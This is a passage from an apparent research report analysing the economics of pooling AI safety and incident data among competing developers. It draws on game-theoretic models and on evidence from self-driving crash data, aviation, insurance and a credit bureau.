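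Each firm also considers only its own share of a loss that would fall on all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem in a race between AI labs for a commercial prize. In an illustrative calibration, three competing labs complete a dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. Competition for the prize explains much of this difference, so even labs that took the whole danger into account would have a reason to hurry.

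The same problem could arise with a safety record. If sharing a record would save each of three firms 30 but cost its owner 40 in sales lost to the other two, the owner would keep it private, even though the industry would gain 90. A firm that bore most of the shared loss would be more willing to give the record away.

### When safety is a selling point

If customers who leave B after an accident mostly move to a safer competitor, the commercial models apply much more directly. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) point out that a competitor may pick up some of the sales a firm loses after a security breach. If a firm profits from its competitor's breaches, that alone gives it a reason to withhold information that would prevent them.

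Tsoy analyses how competition affects spending on safety data when accidents raise a firm's costs. Each firm buys data for safety training until another record costs more than it saves. Competing firms generally buy more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each counts the sales it takes from rivals as a gain, while the rivals' losses partly offset that gain for the industry as a whole.

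Tsoy's formulas imply that, with two firms, a substitutability of 0.8 and accident costs proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of safety records, each firm aims for 29 per cent more safety data than would maximise joint profit. If firms pooled everything, a record would no longer give its owner an advantage over the other members, so firms would have less reason to collect records. A pool could therefore spread existing safety data more widely and still reduce the amount that firms collect. This is an inference, because the firms in Tsoy's model don't pool data.

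Fiercer competition can reduce or increase spending. As the firms' products become closer substitutes, each firm's target for safety data first falls and then rises. Competition shrinks the profits that safety data protect, but it also increases the sales that a safer firm can take from its competitors. With two firms, the target is lowest at a substitutability of two thirds.

More competitors also lower each firm's data target. At a substitutability of 0.8, going from two firms to four cuts each firm's target by about 15 per cent but raises the combined target by about 70 per cent. If the firms' records don't overlap much, the industry has more safety data split across smaller logs, which makes pooling more useful.

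In Tsoy's model, the competing firms all build on one provider's AI model. The provider's safety data protect all of them, much as a pool would, so the firms collect less themselves. But the provider may collect too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of what the firms gain.

A large firm may also have to meet a stricter safety standard than a small one. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) assume that an established firm faces a stricter standard than a new firm because it attracts more attention from the public and regulators. Each firm divides its training data between performance and safety, two goals that partly conflict. The stricter standard makes the established firm use more of its data for safety, which holds back its performance.

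They prove that a new firm can then match the established firm's performance with a limited amount of data, even if the established firm has an unlimited amount. In an example with settings based on language models, the amount of data the new firm needs at first grows in proportion to the established firm's data. It then grows more slowly, so that a 16-fold increase in the established firm's data raises it 8-fold, and eventually it stops growing.

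If larger firms face stricter standards, C's lead in data may matter less than its size suggests. C might refuse or hedge on requests that A would answer, so it would no longer make the right offer to everyone. C would also give up little by sharing records that improve only safety, because the new firm in this model competes on performance. C might want small firms to meet the same standard, since a new firm needs more data to catch up when its standard is closer to the established firm's. The different standards are an assumption of the model, and these consequences for pooling are inferences from it.

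### Lessons from computer security

Economists have studied how firms share information about security breaches, which is closely related to safety data, since the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging firms to exchange it through industry centres. Two of the main models reach opposite conclusions about whether firms will share voluntarily.

In Gordon and colleagues' model, two firms choose how much to spend on security, and spending lowers the chance of a breach. If a firm shares half its security information, half its spending also protects the other firm. Gordon and colleagues deliberately leave out any profit one firm makes from the other's breaches.

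In the simplest version, protection from the other firm works as well as a firm's own. Suppose A and B would each spend 100 without sharing. The table shows what they would spend under three arrangements that give both firms the same protection.

| Arrangement | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 100 | 100 |
| Both share half | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Only B shares half | 50 | 100 |

Both firms save money if both share, but A saves more if it withholds its information while B keeps sharing. Without A's information, B has to spend more, and half of the extra spending protects A. Free-riding can therefore prevent mutual sharing even when firms don't compete for customers.

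Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. The inequality in their proposition, repeated at the end of its proof, has the wrong sign, but they correctly state in the proof's closing sentence that a firm's costs rise as it shares more. Their conclusion is slightly too strong. If B shares nothing, A's costs are the same however much A shares, so A sharing alone is also an equilibrium. The model rules out mutual sharing, and even a small cost of sending information would rule out one-sided sharing too.

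Forcing firms to share would reduce their total costs, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more secure. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the firms use the whole benefit to spend less on security. In another example, a firm that receives information cuts its spending so far that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent.

This model fits red-team data better than it fits incident records. If A shares its red-team results, B can skip the same tests and may have less to offer in return. But a firm collects many incident records just by serving customers, so sharing A's records is less likely to reduce how many B collects.

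Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful conclusion in a model where the two firms do compete. The firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing is risky because news of a breach may leak and drive customers away. As an example, Gal-Or and Ghose cite the security firm Next Generation Software Services, which in 2003 accused the reporting centre CERT of passing its information to third parties. The firm believed these included potential competitors, and it cut ties with CERT.

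A firm that shares security data benefits indirectly. When firm A shares, customers trust firm B's security more, so demand for B's product rises. B then raises its price, which lets A charge more too. A gains more from B's higher price when the two products compete more closely. Gal-Or and Ghose prove that, under their assumptions, firms share more when their products are closer substitutes. They also find that larger firms share more, because they gain on more sales.

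Suppose security spending is fixed and leaks never send customers from one firm to the other. Under the paper's formulas, with suitable values for the other terms, a firm then shares a tenth of its information when substitutability is 0.2 and four tenths when it is 0.8.

Tsoy and Konstantinov find instead that closer substitutes make firms less willing to share. Their result holds whether firms compete on price or output, so the type of competition doesn't explain the conflict. The papers make different assumptions about how A's data affect demand for A's own product.

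In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, A's information brings new customers to B without taking any from A, apart from those A loses through leaks. But the products are substitutes, so if only B's product became more attractive, some of A's customers would switch. A can avoid this loss only if customers also come to value its own product more, so the model contains a hidden benefit to A. Under the customer preferences in the paper's appendix, if sharing adds 1 to the value of B's product, it must also add γ, the substitutability, to the value of A's.

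A rise in what customers will pay affects profit in the same way as an equal fall in unit cost, so Tsoy and Konstantinov's condition for price competition also applies to this benefit. A must gain more than γ/(2 − γ²) for each unit B gains.

| Substitutability | Gain A needs for each 1 that B gains | Gain implied by Gal-Or and Ghose's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
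| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

When the firms' products are closer substitutes, A needs a larger gain from pooling to make it worthwhile. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, A gains only from the data it receives, so its gain doesn't rise to match. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, A's gain rises with substitutability and stays above what A needs, before subtracting any losses from leaks. This explanation comes from a calculation that combines the two models, not from a published theorem.

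In Gal-Or and Ghose's extensions of their model, neither firm shares if sharing reduces demand for the other firm's product. Sharing also becomes less attractive if the shared information lowers the other firm's cost per unit, because that firm then has a reason to cut its price.

For AI developers, the answer therefore depends partly on whether sharing safety data makes customers trust the sharing firm as well as the recipient. At a substitutability of 0.8, a firm that got no data in return would need to gain at least 59 per cent as much as its competitor. That seems difficult if the exchange is confidential, since customers may know that a firm belongs to a pool but not what it contributes. Membership could still build trust in every member, but a firm could gain it while sharing very little.

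### Records that reveal progress

Some safety records show competitors what a model can do as well as how it fails. If a developer warns that its model can find serious flaws in widely used software, competitors learn that such a model can be built. Anthropic gave such a warning in April 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and began helping other organisations fix their software.

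*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model of when labs will stay silent. Public records don't show whether Anthropic's warning changed a competitor's plans. But Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, which suggests that labs respond to signs of progress.

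In Ding's model, a lab finds evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. The lab knows whether its research is at an advanced stage, but its competitor doesn't. If the lab publishes a verified warning, outside defenders can reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt both firms. The competitor sees the warning and decides whether to make its next research investment sooner.

The warning confirms a danger, which makes speeding up riskier for the competitor, but it also suggests that the lab may be ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. Let *q* be the chance that a lab with such evidence is advanced, and *u* the chance at which the competitor would be indifferent about speeding up. If *q* is no higher than *u*, warnings never make the competitor speed up.

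If *q* is higher, the competitor speeds up after a warning with probability *b*/*b*†, or with certainty if *b* is at least *b*†. Here *b* is the lab's benefit from warning, before any costs, and

*b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L)/(*q* − *u*).

An advanced lab loses *K*_H if the competitor speeds up, and a less advanced lab loses a smaller amount, *K*_L. When *b* is below *b*†, the competitor can't respond to every warning by speeding up. If it did, so many advanced labs would stay silent that most remaining warnings would come from less advanced labs, which don't justify speeding up.

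In Ding's numerical example, *q* is 0.7, *u* is 0.6, *K*_H is 3 and *K*_L is 1, so *b*† is 6.6. If *b* is 4, the competitor speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. A less advanced lab publishes if preparing the warning costs less than 3.4, but an advanced lab publishes only if it costs less than 2.2. At a cost of 3, only the less advanced lab would publish the same evidence.

If *q* were 0.5 instead, the competitor would never speed up, and both kinds of lab would publish whenever the cost was below 4. The prediction of silence therefore depends on how strongly a record suggests progress. A record showing that a model can design a weapon probably suggests a lot of progress, while a record of false advice about refunds suggests very little. Jailbreak records probably fall in between, depending on what the model did once its safeguards failed.

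Every lab may stay silent if *b* is no greater than *K*_L, because each expects a competitor to treat any warning as a sign of an advanced lab and speed up. An equilibrium with some warnings also exists under the same conditions. Ding shows that a stricter test of what the competitor could reasonably believe rules out the silent equilibrium, because less advanced labs have more to gain from warning.

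Rewards for warnings can overcome some of this reluctance, but they also attract more pursuit. The table uses Ding's example, in which the cost of preparing a warning varies between labs. It shows the percentage of labs with dangerous evidence that publish it, and compares the risk of an accident with the risk in a market where labs can't send warnings.

| Lab's benefit from warning (*b*) | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Chance that the competitor speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
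|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |

In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident when there is no outside reward. The lab suffers part of the harm from an accident, so it warns only if the defenders' work reduces the risk by more than the competitor's response raises it. A reward that is too large can lead labs to publish warnings that increase the risk overall.

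A confidential channel to defenders works better in the same example. The competitor can't see this channel, and the lab benefits slightly less from using it. When *b* is 4, adding the channel reduces the chance of pursuit after a public warning from 61 to 8 per cent. About a third of advanced labs that report anything use the channel. Both kinds of lab report more often, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

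A pool of competing developers doesn't provide this kind of confidentiality, because its members are the firms most likely to respond. A mediator could pass on a fix without naming its source, but members of a small pool might still guess the source. Records that reveal progress may therefore be safer with outside defenders than with competitors. This is an inference from Ding's model, which has two labs and no pool.

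Under Ding's model, the most secretive firms would be those with valuable leads that they could still lose, so a lead in data doesn't necessarily make C the most secretive. Ding assumes that the competitor still has a chance of catching up. If C were too far ahead to catch, news of its progress would discourage the competitor from trying, and C would have less to fear from issuing a warning.

Sharing much more might also reduce the danger. Gan proves that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, competing labs would slow to the pace that maximises their joint payoff, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its research posed to its own stake. The result requires every lab to do this, since if A and B pooled their findings while C kept its own private, C could still get ahead.

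## How can a pool deal with firms that withhold, falsify or free-ride?

Most of the models so far assume firms hand over true data, which is least likely to hold for incidents. An incident report shows that a firm's product harmed someone, and often nobody outside the firm would notice if the report were missing. If A's assistant gives a customer false advice about a refund and the customer believes it, only A's logs show the mistake. An empty incident log could mean that A has a safe product, doesn't look for failures, or hides them.

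Researchers have designed rules that remove the gain from withholding data, falsifying it, or relying on other firms to collect it. The proofs for these rules assume that records are much more alike than incident reports are.

### Withholding records

In the pool that Colin-Mourre and colleagues describe, each firm declares how many records it has and sends copies of them. A firm that declares too few can still use the records it withholds, so it might hope to lose little while leaving its competitors less well informed. The equal-gain contract, which keeps the ratio between the firms' precisions unchanged, removes this incentive.

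In the earlier example, B has 300 records, A has 100, and a firm with *n* records has a precision of *n*/(*n* + 100). The table shows what happens when one firm under-declares and there are no outside firms.

| Declarations | Records A receives | Records B receives | A's sales per 100 customers | B's sales per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 14 | 100 | 21.3 | 48.0 |
| B declares 200 | 29 | 100 | 23.2 | 47.0 |
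| A declares 50 | 3 | 50 | 20.0 | 47.1 |

B gets all of A's records whether it declares 300 records or 200. But the contract gives A the same percentage improvement that B appears to get, and 100 extra records seem to help more when a firm has 200 than when it has 300. Under-declaring by B therefore increases what A receives. If A under-declares, it loses more directly, because it gets less back.

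Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that if each extra record adds less to precision than the one before, no firm gains by under-declaring, whatever the others declare. Precision didn't always follow that pattern in their hotel-booking data. Even so, a single firm could gain at most 0.04 per cent of its profit by under-declaring. When two firms did it at once, the largest gain was 1.4 per cent.

Over-declaring is harder to rule out. If nobody checked, A could declare 200 records and receive 86 instead of 14. Colin-Mourre and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring firms to deliver the data they declare, but leave open what would happen in a pool without physical delivery. Even delivery may not prevent over-declaring of incident reports, since an AI developer could use its own model to write 100 plausible fake ones.

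### Falsifying what is shared

A firm might also deliberately corrupt the data it sends. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that each estimate the same quantity from their own samples. For AI developers, the quantity could be how often a certain jailbreak works. Each firm sends its estimate to a server, which returns the average. Every firm wants a small error for itself and large errors for its competitors.

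A firm can add random noise to the estimate it sends. Because it knows what it added, it can subtract the noise from the average it gets back, so the noise harms only the other firms. They can protect themselves by giving the average less weight, but as long as they use it at all, more noise does more harm. Dorner and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which every firm adds a finite amount of noise.

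Sharing can still be useful if something limits the noise firms add, perhaps the risk that wild estimates would look suspicious. Suppose there are ten firms, and each would have an average squared error of 1 on its own. Honest sharing reduces this to 0.1. If every firm adds noise with the same variance as the natural error in its estimate, the average squared error is 0.18, still much better than working alone. If the noise has nine times that variance, it rises to 0.53.

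Payments can remove the incentive to add noise. In Dorner and colleagues' scheme, each firm pays *C* times the squared distance between its estimate and the average, and the other firms split the money equally. With ten firms, adding noise with a variance of 100 raises each competitor's squared error by 1 and costs the sender 80*C* after refunds. If the sender gains 1 when its competitors' average squared error rises by 1, honesty is an equilibrium when *C* is more than 1/80. With *N* firms, *C* must be more than 1/((*N* − 1)² − 1). If all the firms are honest, each can expect to receive as much as it pays.

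The rule doesn't work for two firms, so A and B would need a third member. Two firms' estimates are always equally far from their average, so their payments cancel even when one of them lies.

Dorner and colleagues also describe a version without money, in which the server punishes any firm whose estimate looks suspicious by sending it a noisier average. Their original proof missed that a firm willing to ignore the server's average could send unlimited noise without being hurt by the punishment. The corrected theorem assumes that every firm relies on the pool at least a little. All firms in the model have the same amount of data, but the gap in the proof suggests that this punishment would be weakest against a data-rich member, which needs the pool least.

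In experiments with handwriting and Twitter data, simulated participants benefited from adding noise until the penalty was large enough, and then did best with almost none. In the handwriting test, nine in ten honest participants incurred total penalties below 0.006, on a scale where heavy noise raised the trained model's error by 0.042. With the Twitter data, nine in ten incurred penalties below 0.034, and heavy noise raised the error by 0.079. Replacing the average with the median, which extreme values affect less, didn't remove the incentive to cheat, because participants could do as much damage as before by adding more noise.

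### Free-riding on other firms' work

A firm that is honest about its data can still free-ride by collecting very little. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, let each firm choose how many records to produce at a fixed cost per record. They prove that if every member gets a model trained on all the data, only the firm with the lowest cost produces any, and it produces as much as it would have alone. In their example, a law that made self-driving car companies share all their data would lead them to collect less, until each was using about as much data as it did before the law.

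Their solution ties access to contributions. A firm that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Each record beyond that amount gives the firm a model improvement worth slightly more than the record costs, until the firm has the full benefit of the pool.

Suppose each of three identical firms has an accuracy of 0.95 − 2/√*m* with *m* records, and each record costs as much as a 0.001 gain in accuracy is worth. The accuracy formula is one of the paper's, with numbers chosen for convenience.

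| Arrangement | Records produced | Each firm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm works alone | 100 each, kept separate | 75% |
| Every member gets everything | 100 in total | 75% |
| Access depends on contribution | 223 each, 668 in total | 87% |

In the last row, every firm contributes enough to receive all the pooled data, so the mediator never has to carry out its threat to withhold data. The firms are no better off than they were alone, because the cost of the extra records cancels out their gain. Customers get the benefit, which is a good result if the data prevent harm.

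A firm with lower data-collection costs must contribute more before it gets anything back. A data-rich developer that collects records cheaply from its many users would therefore face the highest threshold. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the mediator knows or can verify these costs. They also extend the rule to unknown costs, but the mediator must then give up some of the extra data to get firms to reveal their costs.

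If the problem is too expensive for any firm to work on alone, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. The operator can prevent this by promising to contribute some data of its own. A safety pool could start with the operator's red-team results.

The model leaves out competition, since each firm cares only about its own accuracy and costs. The threat may also be hard to believe when the data concern safety, because a mediator that knows how to fix a dangerous fault may be unwilling to withhold the fix from a firm whose customers are at risk. Firms that expect this have less reason to contribute. The mediator could give urgent fixes to everyone and make access to other data, such as full sets of test attacks, depend on contributions. This option is an inference, and it would weaken the incentive the theorem relies on.

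### Repeated dealing and the threat of exclusion

Firms that expect to keep using a pool have a further reason to be honest. *Crowdsourcing Market Information from Competitors* (de Zegher and Lo, 2020) describes a platform for firms in developing countries that compete with each other and know little about market prices. The platform discloses only part of the information it collects, so that every firm benefits and none loses customers to a better-informed competitor. De Zegher and Lo show that firms will accept this arrangement if the shared information is valuable enough. According to Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, the scheme depends on the firms interacting repeatedly, and it involves many small firms with no data-rich outside rival. MIT Sloan (2020) reported that de Zegher and Lo were testing the platform in a field experiment in Indonesia.

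Repetition can keep members honest because a firm expelled for cheating loses the future benefits of membership. Suppose an honest member earns 1 more per quarter than it would outside the pool, and could earn another 3 per quarter by hiding its worst incidents. It values profit a quarter from now at 90 per cent of the same profit today. If the pool always caught and expelled cheats, the firm would be honest, because cheating would gain it 3 once and lose it future profits worth 9 today. If the pool might miss the cheating, the firm would be honest only if the chance of detection each quarter was at least one in three.

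That chance could be high for an accident that goes to court, but is close to zero for a near miss that only the firm's staff saw.

Exclusion also deters a data-rich firm less. In the opening example, C would learn of only a seventh as many new failures as A or B if all three pooled everything. If C's gain from honest membership were also a seventh of the amount calculated above, C would hide its incidents even if the pool were certain to catch it.

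The threat of losing access can be stronger in a larger pool. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* shows that when firms lose access by opting out, having more firms widens the range of conditions in which they all choose to share. The theorem applies to identical firms and covers whether they take part, not whether they tell the truth.

### When the records are incident reports

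The equal-gain contract discourages a firm from declaring too few records but doesn't stop it from choosing which ones to leave out. If B hides its ten most serious incidents and declares 290 records instead of 300, A's allotment rises from 14.3 records to 15.1. B's only penalty for hiding the reports its competitors most need is that A gets about one more ordinary report. The guarantee would hold only if the records were interchangeable, as Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume.

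Dorner and colleagues' penalty treats unusual data as suspicious, but a failure that no other firm has seen may be the most useful one to report. Dorner and colleagues warn that firms with unusual data might therefore stay out of the pool, and that a large enough group of firms could shift the average by lying together. The penalty could still work for numbers that several firms measure in the same way, such as a jailbreak's success rate on a shared test.

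Rewarding firms for the number of incidents they report would also be a mistake. A firm with a safer product has fewer incidents to report, and any firm could raise its count by reporting trivial ones. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that their rule needs records of equal value and that a pool may have to check for fake data. Red-team data come closer to meeting these conditions. A pool should want to encourage more testing, and a mediator can run a reported attack to see whether it works.

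Exclusion carries over best to incident reports because it doesn't require uniform records, provided the pool can detect cheating. Overlap between logs helps with detection. If B and C have both seen a fault many times in similar products, A's failure to report it looks suspicious. But this check works less well against the firm with the most data. In the opening example, C could leave out the 30 failures that only it has recorded, and no other firm's log would contradict it.

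### Who could run the pool?

Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat information as the second most important priority for AI security. The operator of such a system has to be able to check firms' reports, and firms have to trust it with them. The table compares four possible mediators, based on inferences from what each could see and do rather than on measurements.

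| Mediator | What it could check | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Whether reported attacks work, and whether members' reports agree | Faults and signs of progress, to competitors |
| Government agency | Firms' internal logs, if the law lets it inspect them | Evidence of wrongdoing, to regulators and courts |
| Insurer | Losses for which a firm claims payment | Evidence of risk, to the staff who set premiums |
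| Cryptographic protocol | Whether the agreed calculation ran correctly | Only what the results reveal |

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum has the technical knowledge to judge a report, but it usually can't search a member's logs for what the member didn't report. Any information it leaked would also go to the firms best able to exploit it. A security firm broke with CERT in 2003 because it suspected this kind of leak.

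A government agency could inspect logs and punish false reports, but firms might then record less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that governments require disclosure of severe incidents and run a separate, voluntary database of anonymised reports. This division makes sense because outsiders are more likely to notice a hidden severe incident than a hidden near miss, so reports of near misses depend on the firm's goodwill.

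The paper also proposes that insurers build a shared incident database and demand a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A firm would then have to explain what went wrong before it was paid. But insurers would learn little about near misses, which don't lead to claims and which a firm might hide to keep its premiums down. Most insurance for AI agents also comes from general policies that don't mention AI, so insurers may not yet know which of their claims involve it.

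A cryptographic protocol protects best against leaks because nobody sees the raw records. But it can't verify that a report is true, and it prevents anyone from reading the reports to spot false ones. It could still calculate Dorner and colleagues' penalties, since these depend only on what the firms submit.

Removing names from the reports gives firms limited protection, because three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

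A pool could also use one organisation to check reports and another to distribute them. Suppose an independent auditor reads a random tenth of each member's logs, recognises any incident it finds, and tells the pool only whether the member reported it. A firm that hid ten incidents would have a 65 per cent chance of being caught, well above the one in three needed in the earlier calculation. A firm that hid only one would have a 10 per cent chance of being caught, so random audits would do little to get a single serious failure reported.

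## Does competition raise or lower sharing in other industries?

In other industries, competition usually seems to make firms share less data, but researchers have mostly studied competition from the firms that would receive it. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's theory instead concerns a better-informed competitor that stays out of the pool. There is much less evidence on this case, and most of it is indirect.

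Suppose three hospitals in a city are considering exchanging patient records, and a fourth opens nearby. If it would join the exchange, it adds inside competition, because the others would be giving their records to one more hospital that could use them to win patients. If it stays out, it adds outside competition. It takes patients from all three whether or not they share, so each has less to lose by helping the other two. It would also need to hold more data than they do to match the theory's outside rival.

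The city has four hospitals in both cases, so studies that measure competition by the number of firms, their market shares or the ease of entering the market mix the two kinds together. Such a study could find that sharing falls as competition grows even if the theory is right, or that sharing rises even if the theory is wrong.

### Crash data at self-driving-car companies

Crash data from self-driving cars is the closest case to AI incident records, since the cars' makers record crashes and near-crashes and use the recordings to train software. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations during 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Six worked for traditional carmakers or their suppliers, and six for organisations that specialise in autonomous driving, one of them a university.

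These companies rarely share crash data beyond what the law requires, which is often only general facts, such as the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. All the interviewees still saw benefits in sharing. One complained that many companies' cars collect the same data over and over in the San Francisco Bay Area. The interviewees also didn't think that privacy or computing costs were serious obstacles. For example, most of their companies already blur faces in the recordings.

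The interviewees worried about how much a competitor could learn from the data. They said a set of crash recordings can show what a company counts as dangerous, how its sensors and machine-learning systems work, where its cars fail, and who might be legally responsible. One interviewee's team looked for people lying on the ground, because cyclists and motorcyclists often end up there after a serious collision. A competitor with the team's recordings could work out that method and copy it. Another interviewee said much of the data came from prototypes the company had never released.

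Crash data also take a lot of work to prepare, because someone has to find and label the few dangerous moments in huge amounts of ordinary driving. One company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label its data. Labelled records therefore cost much more than raw ones, so a pool of them would give its members more reason to free-ride.

Many interviewees believed that their own company led in some kind of data work, although they accepted that no company led in every kind. One said, "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage." In Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's market, by contrast, C already knows everything, and A and B know that it does. If every firm thinks it is ahead in something important, each may expect to give away more than it gets, and none will see a better-informed outsider to pool against. This is an inference from the interviews, as the interviewers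 didn't ask about pooling against a leader.

The interviewees were more open to arrangements in which the raw data stay where they are, such as federated learning, which one company was working on. Several said they would share more readily with universities, which could improve a company's reputation without exposing it as much to competitors.

Sandhaus and colleagues add their own proposals. Companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing how their cars handle them. The law could require firms to share knowledge that is essential for safety while letting them keep design details private. Incentive programmes could cover part of the cost of preparing the data. The interviews suggest that these proposals address the right problem but don't show that any would work.

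The interviews also can't show whether fiercer competition would reduce sharing, because all the interviewees worked in a highly competitive industry and Sandhaus and colleagues didn't study a less competitive one for comparison. They found the interviewees through their own professional contacts, and people willing to talk may be more open than their colleagues. The study provides good evidence of why competing firms withhold safety data, but little evidence of how much they would share if competition changed.

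### Aviation and cyber-security

Aviation is a popular example of competitors sharing safety data. Sandhaus and colleagues credit its success to reporting without punishment, standard formats and clear rules about who governs the data. They also note that the industry has moved from recovering black boxes after crashes to monitoring flight data routinely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a voluntary AI incident database modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Neither work compares how much airlines share when they face more or less competition.

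The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a poor test of how competition affects sharing, because its reports come from individuals such as pilots and air traffic controllers. A pilot who admits a mistake is probably more worried about punishment than about helping another airline. Confidentiality and protection from penalties can remove much of that worry, but they would do less to reassure a company that fears a competitor will use its incident log to build a better product.

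*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that competing insurers already pool data on cyber incidents through CyberAcuView. It also cites the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and turned them into advice on best practice. According to the paper, this helped reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get.

These examples show that competitors can run a pool and that a pool can prevent harm. But an insurer that shares a claim reveals a customer's failure rather than its own, so it has less to hide than an AI developer that shares an incident. Neither example includes figures on how competition affects participation, so they don't show which of the conflicting economic models of cyber-security sharing is right.

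### Lenders that joined a credit bureau

Researchers have better measurements for lenders. Each lender knows which of its own borrowers pay on time, and a credit bureau lets lenders pool that knowledge. Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021), in *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, studied PayNet, a US bureau for business equipment loans and leases that opened in 2001. Their data cover 20,000 randomly chosen borrowers and 218 lenders that joined by 2014, including eight of the ten largest lenders in the market.

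PayNet guarded against several of the problems that a pool of incident data would face. To join, a lender had to share the records of all its past and current contracts. PayNet pulled the records directly from the lender's computer systems, audited them, and checked them against other sources, including public filings in which lenders register their claims to collateral. Lenders that misreported faced expulsion. Members paid to look up individual borrowers and couldn't download the database in bulk, and the reports didn't name the other lenders, so a competitor couldn't use the bureau to list another lender's best customers.

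A safety pool could copy most of these rules but would have trouble replacing the public filings. Those filings might reveal a loan that a lender left out, whereas near misses usually leave no public record.

Liberti and colleagues found that about 3 per cent of borrowers left their lenders each quarter. They looked separately at the markets where a lender already worked and those it could plausibly enter. For a lender that financed trucks in the Northeast, for instance, the new markets were truck financing in other regions.

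Lenders joined sooner when borrowers in their existing markets already switched lenders often. An increase of one standard deviation in switching brought joining forward by about 1.5 years, compared with an average wait of 5.2 years. These lenders had less to lose because they were already struggling to keep their borrowers.

In new markets, by contrast, a one-standard-deviation increase in borrower switching delayed joining the bureau by about 1.6 years. When borrowers switched often, a lender could enter without much help from the bureau. The bureau's records were more valuable when borrowers rarely switched, because newcomers then had trouble telling good applicants from those that other lenders had already turned down.

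So lenders that already faced competition were quicker to share, while those with an advantage to protect held back. This can be reconciled with Tsoy and Konstantinov's result that firms share less when customers can easily swap one firm's product for another's, because in their model sharing doesn't change how easily customers switch. In lending it does, since borrowers have trouble switching partly because other lenders know so little about them, and sharing removes that obstacle. A lender whose borrowers already move freely therefore has less protection to lose by sharing.

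Large lenders with business in many regions tended to join early, whereas in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model of an open treaty, the firms with the most data stay out. Liberti and colleagues explain that large lenders relied on statistical models, which more data could improve, while small specialists relied on their own knowledge of borrowers. But lenders with a larger share of their markets joined later. Market dominance, rather than having a lot of data, therefore made lenders reluctant to share.

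The first 23 lenders joined in 2001 and 2002 without knowing what data they would get in return. Wells Fargo said at the time that "somebody has to take a leap of faith". If large lenders had waited for one another, the bureau might have failed.

#### What happened to lenders that stayed out

As the bureau grew, its members together knew more about borrowers than any outside lender did. To outside lenders, the bureau became something like a competitor with more data.

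Liberti and colleagues looked at borrowers who had contracts with both a member and a non-member. Once the member had shared a borrower's file, the borrower's chance of leaving the non-member in a given quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points from the usual 3 per cent. At that rate, the non-member would lose about 14 in 100 of these borrowers over a year instead of 11 or 12.

When the number of bureau members in a non-member's markets doubled, the non-member's market share fell by about an eighth. Its borrowers also became more likely to pay late, which suggests it was losing some of its better borrowers. Non-members joined sooner when there were more members in their markets, and this effect was stronger for lenders that were already losing more borrowers.

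This is the best evidence from these industries that a better-informed competitor can make a firm more willing to share, but it supports only part of Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's theory. In their market, A and B pool with each other because C is too strong, and they can't get C's data. PayNet offered non-members access to its data if they shared their own. Non-members responded to a data-rich competitor by joining it, and the study doesn't show whether they would have pooled with one another if PayNet had turned them away.

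The data come from the bureau itself, so they include only lenders that eventually joined and would omit any that stayed out and did well. The study can therefore show what made lenders join sooner or later, but not what share of all lenders the bureau's growth would have persuaded. Lenders also chose when to join, and an unmeasured factor may have affected both that choice and how often borrowers switched. Liberti and colleagues did find similar results when they left out the financial crisis, excluded the earliest members or defined markets differently.

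Pooling also helped many borrowers. A borrower's total credit rose by 3.2 per cent compared with similar borrowers after its file entered the bureau. The benefit went mainly to firms with good payment records, and lenders cut credit to existing customers with poor records. Pooling incident records shouldn't divide customers in this way, because fixing a fault helps anyone who might run into it.

### Lenders in a laboratory and across countries

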